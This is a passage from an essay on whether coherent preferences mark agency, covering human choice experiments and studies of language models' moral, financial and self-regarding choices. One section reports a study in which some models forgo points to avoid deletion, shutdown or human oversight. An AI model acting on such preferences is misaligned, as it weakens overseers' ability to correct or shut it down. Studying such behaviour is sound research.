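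Gaps cause a related problem for the random utility model. In most experiments people have to pick one option and can't say they have no preference. The model then allows only strict rankings of all the options. As Regenwetter and colleagues point out, five options have 120 such rankings and more than a thousand times as many transitive preference relations. If the officer preferred nets to surgery and surgery to schooling, but had a gap between nets and schooling and tossed a coin for that pair, her choice rates would be 100%, 100% and 50%. These rates violate the random utility model even though her preferences are acyclic, so a person can fail this test and still be minimally coherent.

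### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that people's preferences cycle comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to choose the better chance between a and e, where the difference is easy to see. Anyone who did both would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

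Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weekly sessions, each participant chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. The first participant picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated the weak utility model, all in the direction he had predicted, and five of the violations were significant by his statistical test.

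In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills, and Tversky again found more intransitive choices than the weak utility model could explain. None of the participants realised that their preferences were intransitive. When one participant was shown his record, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when Tversky explained the rule he seemed to have followed, the participant called it a reasonable way to choose.

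That answer is a problem for the idea that having preferences partly consists in being disposed to revise cycles. The student wanted to correct the result but was content with the method that produced it. Tversky doubted that such choices are irrational. Comparing options one feature at a time and ignoring small differences saves effort and usually works well, and he had designed his gambles to exploit the rare cases where it doesn't. He also found that the cycles depended on how much the gambles differed in their chances of winning. Of 36 other students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he made those differences larger.

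### The reanalyses

Tversky's statistical test did not correctly handle people whose true rate of choosing one option over another is close to one half, and who will therefore often fall on the wrong side of one half in 20 trials. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis with the right method and found only one significant violation of the weak utility model among the eight students.

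Regenwetter and colleagues tested the same data against the random utility model. Six of the eight students made choices at rates that violated the model, but only one student's violations were too large for chance to explain. The first participant, for example, picked a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so under the model he should have picked a over e at least 30% of the time, or in at least six of 20 trials. He did so in three, but they found that chance could account for this and his other violations, even taken together.

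They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 repetitions of every pair from three sets of gambles: Tversky's in current dollars, one with equal expected winnings, and one with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, 23 fitted the random utility model perfectly and only two, both from the same student, violated it significantly. By comparison, none of the 1,000 sets that the researchers simulated from randomly chosen rates outside the model fitted it perfectly.

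The students' choices were therefore far from random, but a good fit doesn't show that each student had a transitive ranking on every occasion. The first participant picked a over b 75% of the time and a over e only 15%. If we take those rates at face value and assume he always had a transitive ranking, he must have ranked e above a and a above b at least 60% of the time. In those rankings, he preferred the best chance of winning to the biggest prize, but also preferred the worst chance to a slightly better one. Alternating between a ranking by prize and a ranking by chance would not produce this pattern, because he would then have picked a over b as often as he picked a over e. The random utility model permits these odd rankings, and nothing in the data explains why he would have them, whereas Tversky's rule explains the pattern.

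Others still defend that kind of explanation. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of the gamble experiment and found that a model in which people compare options feature by feature fitted most individuals very well. Many of these individuals violated the weak utility model where the feature-by-feature model predicted they would. However, Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests and found few people whose choices fitted any version of the rule Tversky had used to design his gambles. The safest reading is that some people's preferences may cycle when the options are designed to produce cycles, but that most people's choices give no clear evidence of cycles even then.

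Animals show a similar mixture. In 2001, Thomas Waite reported intransitive choices in food-hoarding grey jays. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed his data and found that four of the 12 birds significantly violated the random utility model, a larger share than among the students they had tested.

### Moral judgements

Moral choices might be less orderly than choices between gambles, since people can't settle them by comparing two numbers. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) asked 28 people to judge between violations of different moral principles, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. All 28 satisfied both the weak utility model and the general random utility model. But a model that allowed fewer errors in following a single ranking performed poorly. So their choices were compatible with a ranking but did not follow one closely.

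The fit with the random utility model is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks. Wasson and colleagues count this study among those that pool choices about different stories. They also show that averaging can turn choices that violate the model into choices that fit it, but never the reverse. For example, if someone's judgements cycled in one direction for one set of stories and in the opposite direction for another, the average could be an even split on every pair, which the model allows.

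People's moral judgements also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 people in total. When participants rated each act separately, they judged it worse to kill one person directly to save many others than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. When they considered the two acts together, they judged the opposite.

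### Spending a budget

Economists usually test coherence with choices made within a budget instead of repeated choices between pairs. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle cost less, her purchase reveals a strict preference, assuming that she would rather have more than less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict one. It is Suzumura consistency applied to purchases. Sydney Afriat's theorem implies that a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when a utility function that increases with every good could account for them.

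In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used the axiom to test 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The prices of the accounts changed each round.

Suppose that in one round a red point costs £1 and a blue point £2, and a participant with £100 buys 20 red and 40 blue. In another round the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 red and 20 blue. Each bundle would have cost only £80 in the round where she bought the other. So she has revealed a strict preference for each over the other, which violates the axiom.

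The study measured how serious such violations were by shrinking the budgets until the violations disappeared. Here the budgets have to shrink to 80% of their size, so the participant scores 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1, and the average score was about 0.88. People with higher scores also tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers allowed for income and education, though this doesn't show that consistency made them wealthier.

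This method makes no separate allowance for varying preferences, so someone whose attitude to risk was orderly within each round but changed between rounds, like the adviser who moves between classrooms, could get a low score. It is also easy to get a high score without much thought. Someone who always puts all her money in the red account is perfectly consistent, even though she buys red points when blue ones cost half as much and are just as likely to pay.

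### Preferences made for the occasion

Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment in which students chose between two jobs that differed only in pay and holidays. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday, and job B paid $36,500 with five days. Most students chose B. The researchers later asked them what salary would make a job with five days of holiday exactly as good as A. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred A to B.

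Psychologists call this a preference reversal. They first observed it with gambles, where, as Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, explains, people quite often choose the one they value less highly. He notes that there are two ways to interpret it. One is that the preferences are intransitive. If a student says that $40,000 with five days of holiday (job C) would be as good as A, then she prefers B to A, regards A and C as equals, and prefers C to B because it offers more money for the same holidays:

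B ≻ A ~ C ≻ B.

One of these links is a tie, so the student violates Suzumura consistency but not acyclicity. The other interpretation is that the method of asking changes her preference, so she prefers B when she chooses and A when she names a salary. She then has no single set of preferences that could be transitive or intransitive.

Kim accepts the second interpretation and concludes that if people often construct their preferences for the decision in front of them, there may be no standing preferences for a coherence requirement to govern. He also argues that people could not meet a demand for coherence across every possible decision, because they would have to evaluate, in complete detail, every way the world might be. He compares this to asking people to rank sounds too high for humans to hear by how much they startle dogs. Insisting that the ranking be transitive would be silly, because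 nobody can make the judgements. Even a demand to consider everything relevant would be too much, since almost anything can matter when someone plans a weekend.

Kim therefore requires coherence only within a single decision, relative to the goal the person adopts for it. A marathon runner who wants to finish without lasting injury should prefer finishing in temporary pain to giving up in good health, and giving up in good health to finishing with permanent damage. With another goal, she could rationally rank these outcomes differently.

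This permits some strange choices. Someone who adopts the goal of making as much money as possible can rationally be indifferent between two bets with the same expected winnings, even if one of them comes with a flogging. Kim replies that the person has still gone wrong in choosing that goal, which is a separate decision with its own standard of coherence. Similarly, the students with the job offers may be rational in each task but lack a coherent strategy for choosing goals across the two tasks. So on his view people can be rational at one level and irrational at another, and we should stop calling them simply rational or irrational.

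His argument is more convincing against completeness than against acyclicity. Nobody can rank every possible state of the world, but a person can avoid cycles without doing so, since gaps in a ranking never create them. Acyclicity is still hard to maintain, because a new preference may complete a cycle with preferences the person formed for other decisions and has forgotten. Constantly checking for such cycles would be a heavy burden. A local requirement avoids this burden, but it also doesn't apply to the officer as long as she chooses between two programmes at a time with a separate goal for each choice. It clearly applies to her when all three programmes are available at once.

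### Where to set the threshold for agency

If agency required perfect coherence, careful testing would show that most people are not agents. The average participant in the Dutch study violated the generalised axiom, and some of Tversky's students may have had cyclic preferences. Whether a person passed would also depend on which gambles the tester used. More than twice as many students met Tversky's screening criterion with one set of gambles as with another, and it would be absurd to think that changing the size of a black sector on a disc could turn agents into non-agents. Someone could defend the strict standard by adopting the random utility model, which nearly everyone seems to satisfy. But under that model a person may have a different ranking each time she chooses, and an agent whose preferences last for only one choice is not much better than one with cyclic preferences.

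A graded standard fits the evidence better, and it agrees with Davidson's view that incoherence makes a person's thoughts less determinate by degrees. But it needs a measure, and the available measures disagree. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who compares 102 objects, numbered 0 to 101, and prefers the higher-numbered one in every pair but one. If the exception is that he prefers 0 to 2, his preferences contain one cycle of three objects. If he prefers 0 to 101 instead, they contain 100 such cycles. In both cases reversing one preference would restore order, so it is unclear whether the second case is a hundred times worse or no worse.

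A graded standard also needs a cut-off to separate agents from non-agents, and any particular number looks arbitrary. Choi and colleagues found that people with more education and higher incomes had higher budget scores on average. A cut-off near the average would therefore exclude poorer and less educated people more often than others, though nobody seriously thinks they are less able to act. A cut-off low enough to avoid this, such as doing better than chance, would admit almost everyone, but it would also admit any simple device that chooses in a regular way, so it would do little to identify agents. One could avoid a cut-off by holding that agency comes in degrees, but then a criterion based on coherence would no longer sort beings into agents and non-agents.

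The philosopher Susan Hurley offered a local standard in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003). She argued that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons in some contexts without being able to apply the same reasoning elsewhere. Hurley cites an experiment in which a chimpanzee received whichever of two dishes of sweets she did not point to. The chimpanzee kept pointing to the fuller dish and so kept getting fewer sweets. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals she had learned, she pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward.

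A two-year-old may be in a similar position. He might pull a chair to a shelf to reach his favourite toy, try a different chair when the first is too heavy, and still ask for a different breakfast every time his mother names one. A test of all his choices would show little order in them. On the local standard, his pursuit of the toy is enough to make him an agent, which seems right.

The local standard still requires someone to decide where each island ends. If an observer may treat every choice as a separate context, any being is coherent everywhere, just as any being is coherent if we may split its options without limit. Hurley prevents this by requiring that the animal be able to use different means to the same end and the same means to different ends, and that it be capable of making mistakes. But these conditions do more to identify an agent than the absence of cycles does, so someone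 who relies on them has largely stopped using coherence as the criterion. Islands can also conflict. If a person prefers job A when she thinks about salaries and job B when she has to choose, the local standard makes her an agent in both settings but doesn't determine which job she prefers.

These drawbacks seem easier to accept than excluding most of humanity or choosing an arbitrary score. If Hurley is right, a being can be an agent even if some of its preferences form a cycle. It needs some range of situations in which its choices are orderly enough for us to tell what it is trying to do and when it has failed, though this leaves open whether such order is sufficient for agency. The officer, whose cycle covers only three programmes, easily meets this condition.

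## Tests of preference coherence in language models

Language models are in some ways easier to test than people. A model doesn't remember earlier questions unless they are in the same conversation, so researchers can repeat a choice as often as they like. Often they don't need to, because the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a digit) and then draws one. If the prompt asks for "1" or "2", researchers may be able to read the probability of each answer directly, whereas Tversky had to estimate his students' rates from 20 trials. In these experiments, saying that a model "picks" or "ranks" something means only that the model gives that answer a higher probability, or gives it more often.

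### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues used this method to test whether models' judgements of wrongness fit any ranking. They took seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restriction of liberty, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violation of sanctity. Each block contained one short situation of each kind. In the most severe block, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and a US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. In each prompt, they showed the model two situations from one block and asked for the number of the morally worse one. Each block had 21 pairs, so with six blocks and two orders of presentation, each model produced 12 sets of 21 probabilities.

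The study tested five models between January and April 2026 and read every answer before the model wrote any reasoning. The table shows how many sets fitted a single ranking followed at least half the time (weak utility), a single ranking followed at least nine times in ten (high certainty), and a mixture of strict rankings (random utility).

| Language model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
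|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that only GPT-5.2 came close to the structure that an evaluation of moral competence would require. But the failures are milder than these totals suggest. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to pick a winner from each of 21 pairs fit a ranking, or about one in 400. Coin tosses would therefore almost never pass the weak utility test, which the models passed 60% of the time. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 contain one cycle among the 35 possible groups of three situations, and the worst contains five. Coin tosses would produce almost nine on average.

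One of the cycles is hard to dismiss as an accident, because GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both have it in either order of presentation. It involves a staff member who interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a retired general who says he would never buy an American product. The two models resemble the officer who ranks 20 programmes consistently except for three in the middle.

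The low score for the random utility model, 13 sets out of 60, needs careful interpretation because a set failed the test for any violation, however small. In the fourth block, one of GPT-5.2's sets followed a single ranking at least nine times in ten and still failed. Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities, so there was no sampling error to allow for. Regenwetter and colleagues, who tested students, excused violations that chance could explain, so the students' near-perfect record is not comparable with this score.

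### The position of the options

Swapping the order of the two situations in each prompt changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, although the order should make no difference to which situation is worse. The table shows how the swap affected Grok's results in the most severe block.

| Rank | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | Man stops his wife leaving home | Ambassador jokes about Americans |
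| 2 | Boy sets traps to kill stray cats | Boy laughs at an amputee |
| 3 | Professor gives an unfair grade | Woman sprays graffiti on a courthouse |
| 4 | Drunk man propositions a whole bar | Drunk man propositions a whole bar |
| 5 | Boy laughs at an amputee | Professor gives an unfair grade |
| 6 | Woman sprays graffiti on a courthouse | Boy sets traps to kill stray cats |
| 7 | Ambassador jokes about Americans | Man stops his wife leaving home |

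Both rankings put laughing at the amputee above the graffiti, but they disagree on the other 20 pairs, for which Grok favoured the same option number after the situations swapped places. Both rankings are nevertheless transitive, and the one on the right is the only set of Grok's that satisfied the high-certainty model.

Position alone can therefore produce a transitive ranking. If the situations have a fixed sequence and every prompt shows the earlier one first, a model that always answers "1" will rank them in that sequence, whatever they describe. Gemini and Llama 4 also favoured the same number for 20 of the 21 pairs in the fifth block, and all four of those sets are among the 36 that passed. So the weak utility score may overstate how orderly the models' moral judgements are, even though most of the failures are mild.

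It's hard to see how the position of a sentence could make cruelty to cats worse, so it would be a weak defence of Grok to treat "the traps, listed first" and "the traps, listed second" as different options, as Herb did with his shares in Fiat. A better defence is that Grok had no settled view but had to answer, so its choice depended on position, as it might have on a coin toss. On this defence, Grok didn't reverse its values, but it had a view on almost none of the pairs. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of presentation, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the effect is larger in language models.

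Position has a similar effect on choices about money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, again without reasoning first. In a typical choice, one portfolio had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other had an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% (standard deviation measures how widely returns vary). When they offered the same portfolio twice, labelled A and B, nine of the twelve models gave one label at least 95% of the probability on average. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it could distort choices between portfolios that a model values almost equally.

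Researchers removed the effect of the option labels by presenting each pair in both orders. Suppose a model favours portfolio X over Y by two to one, and labelling a portfolio A multiplies its odds by four. The odds for X are then eight to one when it is labelled A and one to two when it is labelled B. Averaging the logarithms of these odds recovers the original two to one.

After this correction, Buchanan and Foster tested for cycles by recording how often a model that preferred one portfolio to a second, and the second to a third, also preferred the first to the third. Random choice would score 0.5. They report scores of 0.957 to 1.000 in their discussion, but their results table includes a score of 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. About one in seven of these chains of preferences therefore formed a cycle for Haiku, compared with at most about one in 23 for any other model.

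Removing the position bias probably explains part of the difference from the moral results. The subject matter probably explains some of it too, because a portfolio has only two numbers to weigh, and a simple formula can combine them. Buchanan and Foster scored each portfolio as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. With one value of β for each model, the formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the corrected scores of the open-weight models, those whose developers publish the trained parameters. No comparable formula exists for weighing a cruel joke against a broken curfew.

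The twelve models shared a formula and were all averse to risk, but the most averse had a β almost four times that of the least averse. For example, the formula implies that Qwen 3 8B would take a 14% return with a standard deviation of 40% over an 8% return with a standard deviation of 20%, while Ministral 3 8B would take the 8% return. Buchanan and Foster also trained a version of Llama 3.1 towards two risk attitudes they had chosen, and its choices afterwards closely matched those attitudes.

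The models did much worse when a third portfolio appeared that had a lower return and more risk than either of the others. Such an option is irrelevant to the choice between the first two, so it should not affect the odds between them. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored from 0.122 to 0.920, and the lowest score corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. The odds can change without creating a cycle or reversing a choice, since a model can favour the same portfolio more or less strongly. Buchanan and Foster describe the order of the models' preferences as fairly stable and their intensity as unstable, and minimal coherence concerns only the order.

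### Averages that hide disagreement

Researchers commonly combine a model's answers to many prompts before testing them for coherence. Wasson and colleagues, for example, averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models then satisfied both the weak utility model and the random utility model. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people do. Gemini's averaged answers satisfied the random utility model, although none of its 12 separate sets of answers did.

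Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact, meaning that averaging creates an order the individual answers lack. They add that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' individual sets. This is wrong for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking matches its ranking in the fourth block in both orders of presentation. DeepSeek and Grok each have a set that differs from the averaged ranking only in the order of two adjacent items.

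Wasson and colleagues average over both the two orders of presentation and the six blocks. Averaging over the orders is a reasonable way to cancel position bias, and Buchanan and Foster did much the same. Averaging over the blocks is harder to defend, because it combines different situations under one label. Physical harm, for example, means killing stray cats in one block and hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler in another. Since Wasson and colleagues report only the combined average, we can't tell how orderly each block would look with the position bias removed.

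The agreement about first and last place may also have a simpler explanation. Human raters had judged the physical harm more severe than the disloyalty in every block, so a model might rank them in that order because the examples differed in severity, without giving any general priority to preventing harm. The researchers also did not check whether the models would classify the situations as people do. Neither problem affects the tests for cycles, which need only seven situations and 21 answers.

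Averaging can also produce a cycle where there was none. Wasson and colleagues give an example with three options, x, y and z:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% |

If one set of answers follows the ranking x, y, z and another follows y, z, x, their average can still contain a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. This may explain why Llama 4's averaged answers contain cycles in 11 of the 35 groups of three principles, more than twice as many as in any individual set of its answers.

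Averaging a model's rankings over both orders of presentation may be reasonable for comparing the general leanings of two models. But the average is a poor guide to how Grok will answer a single question about two wrongs, because that question presents them in only one order.

### One noisy ranking or several

Many researchers treat inconsistency in a model's answers as noise around a single ranking. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues took this approach in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and reported that larger models have more coherent preferences.

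Chawla and colleagues tested the assumption itself on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes by funniness, US cities by population, and radioactive isotopes by half-life. They also chose which people to sacrifice in a car accident, a task from an online experiment called the Moral Machine. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers repeated every comparison with four wordings of the prompt, in both orders and with random labels.

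The test ranks the items by average win rate and takes every group of three in that order. If each item had one score and the noise was independent, every group would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if the first item beats the second 70% of the time and the second beats the third 80% of the time, the first should beat the third at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. The test averages the shortfalls over all groups. To estimate how often chance alone would produce an average shortfall as large as the real one, it fits a curve that gives the chance of winning for any gap in average win rates, then simulates 1,000 sets of choices from that curve.

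Chance could almost never explain the shortfall. The shortfall also remained within each wording and order of presentation, so averaging over prompts did not cause it. Beyond what chance would produce, the typical shortfall was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the car accidents but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations. With so many comparisons, even a negligible shortfall can be statistically significant.

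Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the models' choices. They found some cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But someone can fail strong stochastic transitivity without having a cycle, as the doctor does when she tosses a coin between jobs. The language models may sometimes have chosen arbitrarily too, since the experimenters required them to choose every time. A model that followed one ranking but made more mistakes on some pairs than on others would also fail. So failing the test alone rules out a single set of scores with the same kind of noise everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a single ranking.

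Their own proposal is that a model's answers come from several orderings, each consistent. The probability of picking i over j is then

P(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · e^(sᵢₖ) / (e^(sᵢₖ) + e^(sⱼₖ))].

Here πₖ is the share of answers that come from ordering k, sᵢₖ is the score of option i in that ordering, and αₖ is the chance that the answer is a coin toss. The officer who rotates her three criteria would have three orderings with equal shares.

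To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them from the rest. Several orderings usually predicted the hidden choices at least as well as one, with the largest gains on the car accidents and the half-lives. On the car accidents, one ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B's choices, and it favoured children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Human answers needed three orderings. The one with the most weight (59%) resembled Gemma's, and another (26%) favoured doctors, executives and people who crossed legally.

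Chawla and colleagues interpret the orderings in the moral tasks as rival value systems within one model, a "parliament of thoughts", but they admit that they have no independent check on what the orderings represent. The factual tasks are a reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three orderings for city populations. Two of them placed Denver third among the 50 cities, and the main one placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues accept that the orderings in factual tasks reflect confused answers rather than plural values, so the same mathematics can describe either.

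In their formula, each ordering, together with its noise, amounts to a mixture of strict rankings, and so does a coin toss. Any choices the formula can produce therefore satisfy the random utility model. No number of such orderings could exactly reproduce the 47 sets that failed Wasson and colleagues' test of that model, though a few orderings might come close. The two groups tested different language models, so their findings can both be right. Several orderings may predict a model's choices better than one and still not fully explain them.

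Wasson and colleagues would not always consider it a defect for a model to use several preference orderings. A model that serves people with different moral views might need to draw on more than one, but a model that applies a fixed protocol in a high-stakes setting should follow a single ordering nearly every time.

These experiments only partly support Mazeika's finding about size. Gemma 4 31B had smaller shortfalls than the older Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. Qwen 3.6 35B also did better than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and populations, but its shortfall on the car accidents was more than twice as large. In the portfolio experiment, the larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 had slightly fewer cycles than the smaller ones. Since newer models differ from older ones in much besides size, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of size.

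### Trade-offs that affect the model itself

A model might have orderly preferences about portfolios but none about what happens to itself. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested for preferences of the second kind with a simple game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt states that its goal is to get as many as possible. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also has an unwelcome consequence, such as being shut down, having its parameters deleted or working under human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 brings free time instead. Eight models played all six versions, which gives 48 combinations of model and consequence, with 50 runs at every level of severity.

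They counted a combination as coherent if the model's choices changed substantially as the severity rose, either gradually or with one sharp switch. Their results table lists five such combinations out of 48 (10.4%), which agrees with their abstract, but their introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four. In another 17, the change was weak or irregular, and in the remaining 26 they found no trade-off.

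The only gradual change was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restrictions on its capabilities. Even that case is doubtful, because the prompt described restricted capabilities but defined the ends of the scale as no shutdown and the longest shutdown imaginable. The four sharp switches were GPT-4o's response to losing computing power and the responses of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to deletion. Claude 4.1 Opus gave up the points as soon as there was any chance of deletion, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only when the chance reached 50%.

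These figures are weak evidence about minimal coherence. A model that always picks 3 falls into the "no trade-off" group, but its choices fit a consistent ranking in which points matter more than avoiding any threatened penalty. It has also followed the prompt's instructions. The game does not test for cyclic preferences, so it could not show that such a model's preferences are incoherent.

The classification is also overly strict for models that do respond. A response counted as gradual or as a single switch only if the share of answers moved in the same direction at each of ten steps. With only 50 runs per level, chance could easily reverse a small step. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to capability restrictions went from one extreme to the other, with a very large average difference between low and high severity, but it counted as weak because it changed irregularly.

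Mikaelson and colleagues then tested whether the models avoided these consequences only because doing otherwise would make it harder to earn points later. They repeated the game but told the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, which is evidence against that explanation for Gemini. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which they take as partial support for the explanation. But they used ten runs per level instead of 50, and the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, so the smaller sample alone may explain the loss of significance.

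### Reasoning before answering

Wasson and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, tested models that had to answer immediately, without first writing out any reasoning. People often use models that do reason first, which can change the answer. Wasson and colleagues chose immediate answers because they give exact probabilities, and they accept that reasoning might add structure.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choices of several families of models satisfied the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned first complied with these axioms more often than models that did not. Inducing emotions such as fear, either through the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity, reduced compliance modestly, and stronger emotions reduced it further.

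The result may not extend to cases with nothing obvious to calculate, such as those of the interrupted mayor and the insulted woman. Unless the prompt told them otherwise, the reasoning models tended to work out expected values. Given a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100, such a model calculates that the gamble is worth $10 on average and takes it. Ranking gambles by a number in this way rules out cyclic preferences.

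Experiments by Chawla and colleagues suggest that this matters. The experiments included reasoning models and recorded their answers after they had reasoned. The table compares DeepSeek-R1 14B, which reasons first, with Qwen 2.5 14B, a model of the same size that answers directly. The figures are typical shortfalls, in percentage points, beyond what chance would produce.

| Task | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
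|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| City populations | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Half-lives | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Car accidents | 7.8 | 3.9 |

The reasoning model was more orderly on three tasks but much less orderly on the moral one. This is only weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the two models also differ in their training, but it doesn't support the idea that reasoning alone will make moral choices coherent.

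A direct test would give a reasoning model the situations that Wasson and colleagues used and repeat each choice often enough to estimate its probability. It would cancel the position bias within each block before looking for cycles, and it could allow the model to answer that neither situation is worse. None of the five studies does this. Wasson and colleagues' method also excludes Anthropic's Claude models, which do not provide the necessary probabilities, though repeated sampling would avoid this problem. The five studies also do not cover later flagship models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

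## From coherent preferences to agency and moral evaluation

Suppose a language model's moral judgements in a test all fit a single ranking, whatever order the options are presented in. The model would be coherent, but so are many things that hardly anyone would call agents, let alone blame.

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18°C and off above it is one of them. An observer can describe it as preferring temperatures nearer to 18, with the utility function

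u(t) = −|t − 18|.

This ranking is complete and transitive, but the observer supplied it. The thermostat only puts a switch in one of two positions, and a cycle of strict preferences needs at least three options, so its behaviour cannot be incoherent.

A chess program has more opportunities for cyclic preferences, since a typical position allows about thirty moves. But such programs usually score each move and play the one with the highest score, and a ranking by score can't contain a cycle. A program that assigned random scores and stuck to them would be just as coherent, even though it would play terribly.

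Majority votes among a company's directors can produce cyclic preferences even if each director's preferences are coherent, so unless one person decides everything, the company needs procedures to prevent cycles. Coherence is therefore some evidence that a company's members are acting as one, but in a thermostat or a chess program it is evidence of very little.

### Predicting what a system will do

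We can explain what the thermostat lacks by asking whether attributing preferences to it helps anyone predict its behaviour. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can trace the electricity through its circuits (the physical stance) or work through its program, assuming that nothing breaks (the design stance). Neither is feasible for a human opponent, who does better to work out the best move, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make it (the intentional stance). In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires.

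The strategy starts from coherence, since the predictor assumes that the system is perfectly rational and revises this assumption downward when its behaviour falls short. Dennett points out that without some assumption of this kind, the predictor could never rule out that the system will do something utterly stupid, and so could predict nothing. Davidson's interpreter makes a similar assumption, but Dennett judges it by the predictions it yields. The officer's cyclic preferences do little damage by this standard, because anyone who knows them can predict her choice from any two of the programmes and fails only when all three are available.

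The strategy also applies too widely. Dennett uses it on thermostats and clams, and reports an electrician's explanation that lightning wants to find the best way to ground. One way to exclude such cases is to point out that we can already predict everything a thermostat does from its wiring, so attributing desires to it adds nothing. Jonathan Bennett makes this point in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* with what he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to different sensations, and a purely physiological account would not reveal what these behaviours have in common, whereas describing a thermostat as a switch leaves out nothing comparable.

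A very intelligent observer might not need the intentional stance for people either. *The intentional stance*, a teaching page at Lancaster University, discusses Dennett's answer. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and argues that they would still miss real patterns in human behaviour, so whether people have beliefs doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. Bennett's condition makes this answer more convincing by requiring a pattern that physics leaves out. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, also asks for some unity of purpose, but as a condition on theories that explain agency by real representations inside a system instead of patterns in its behaviour.

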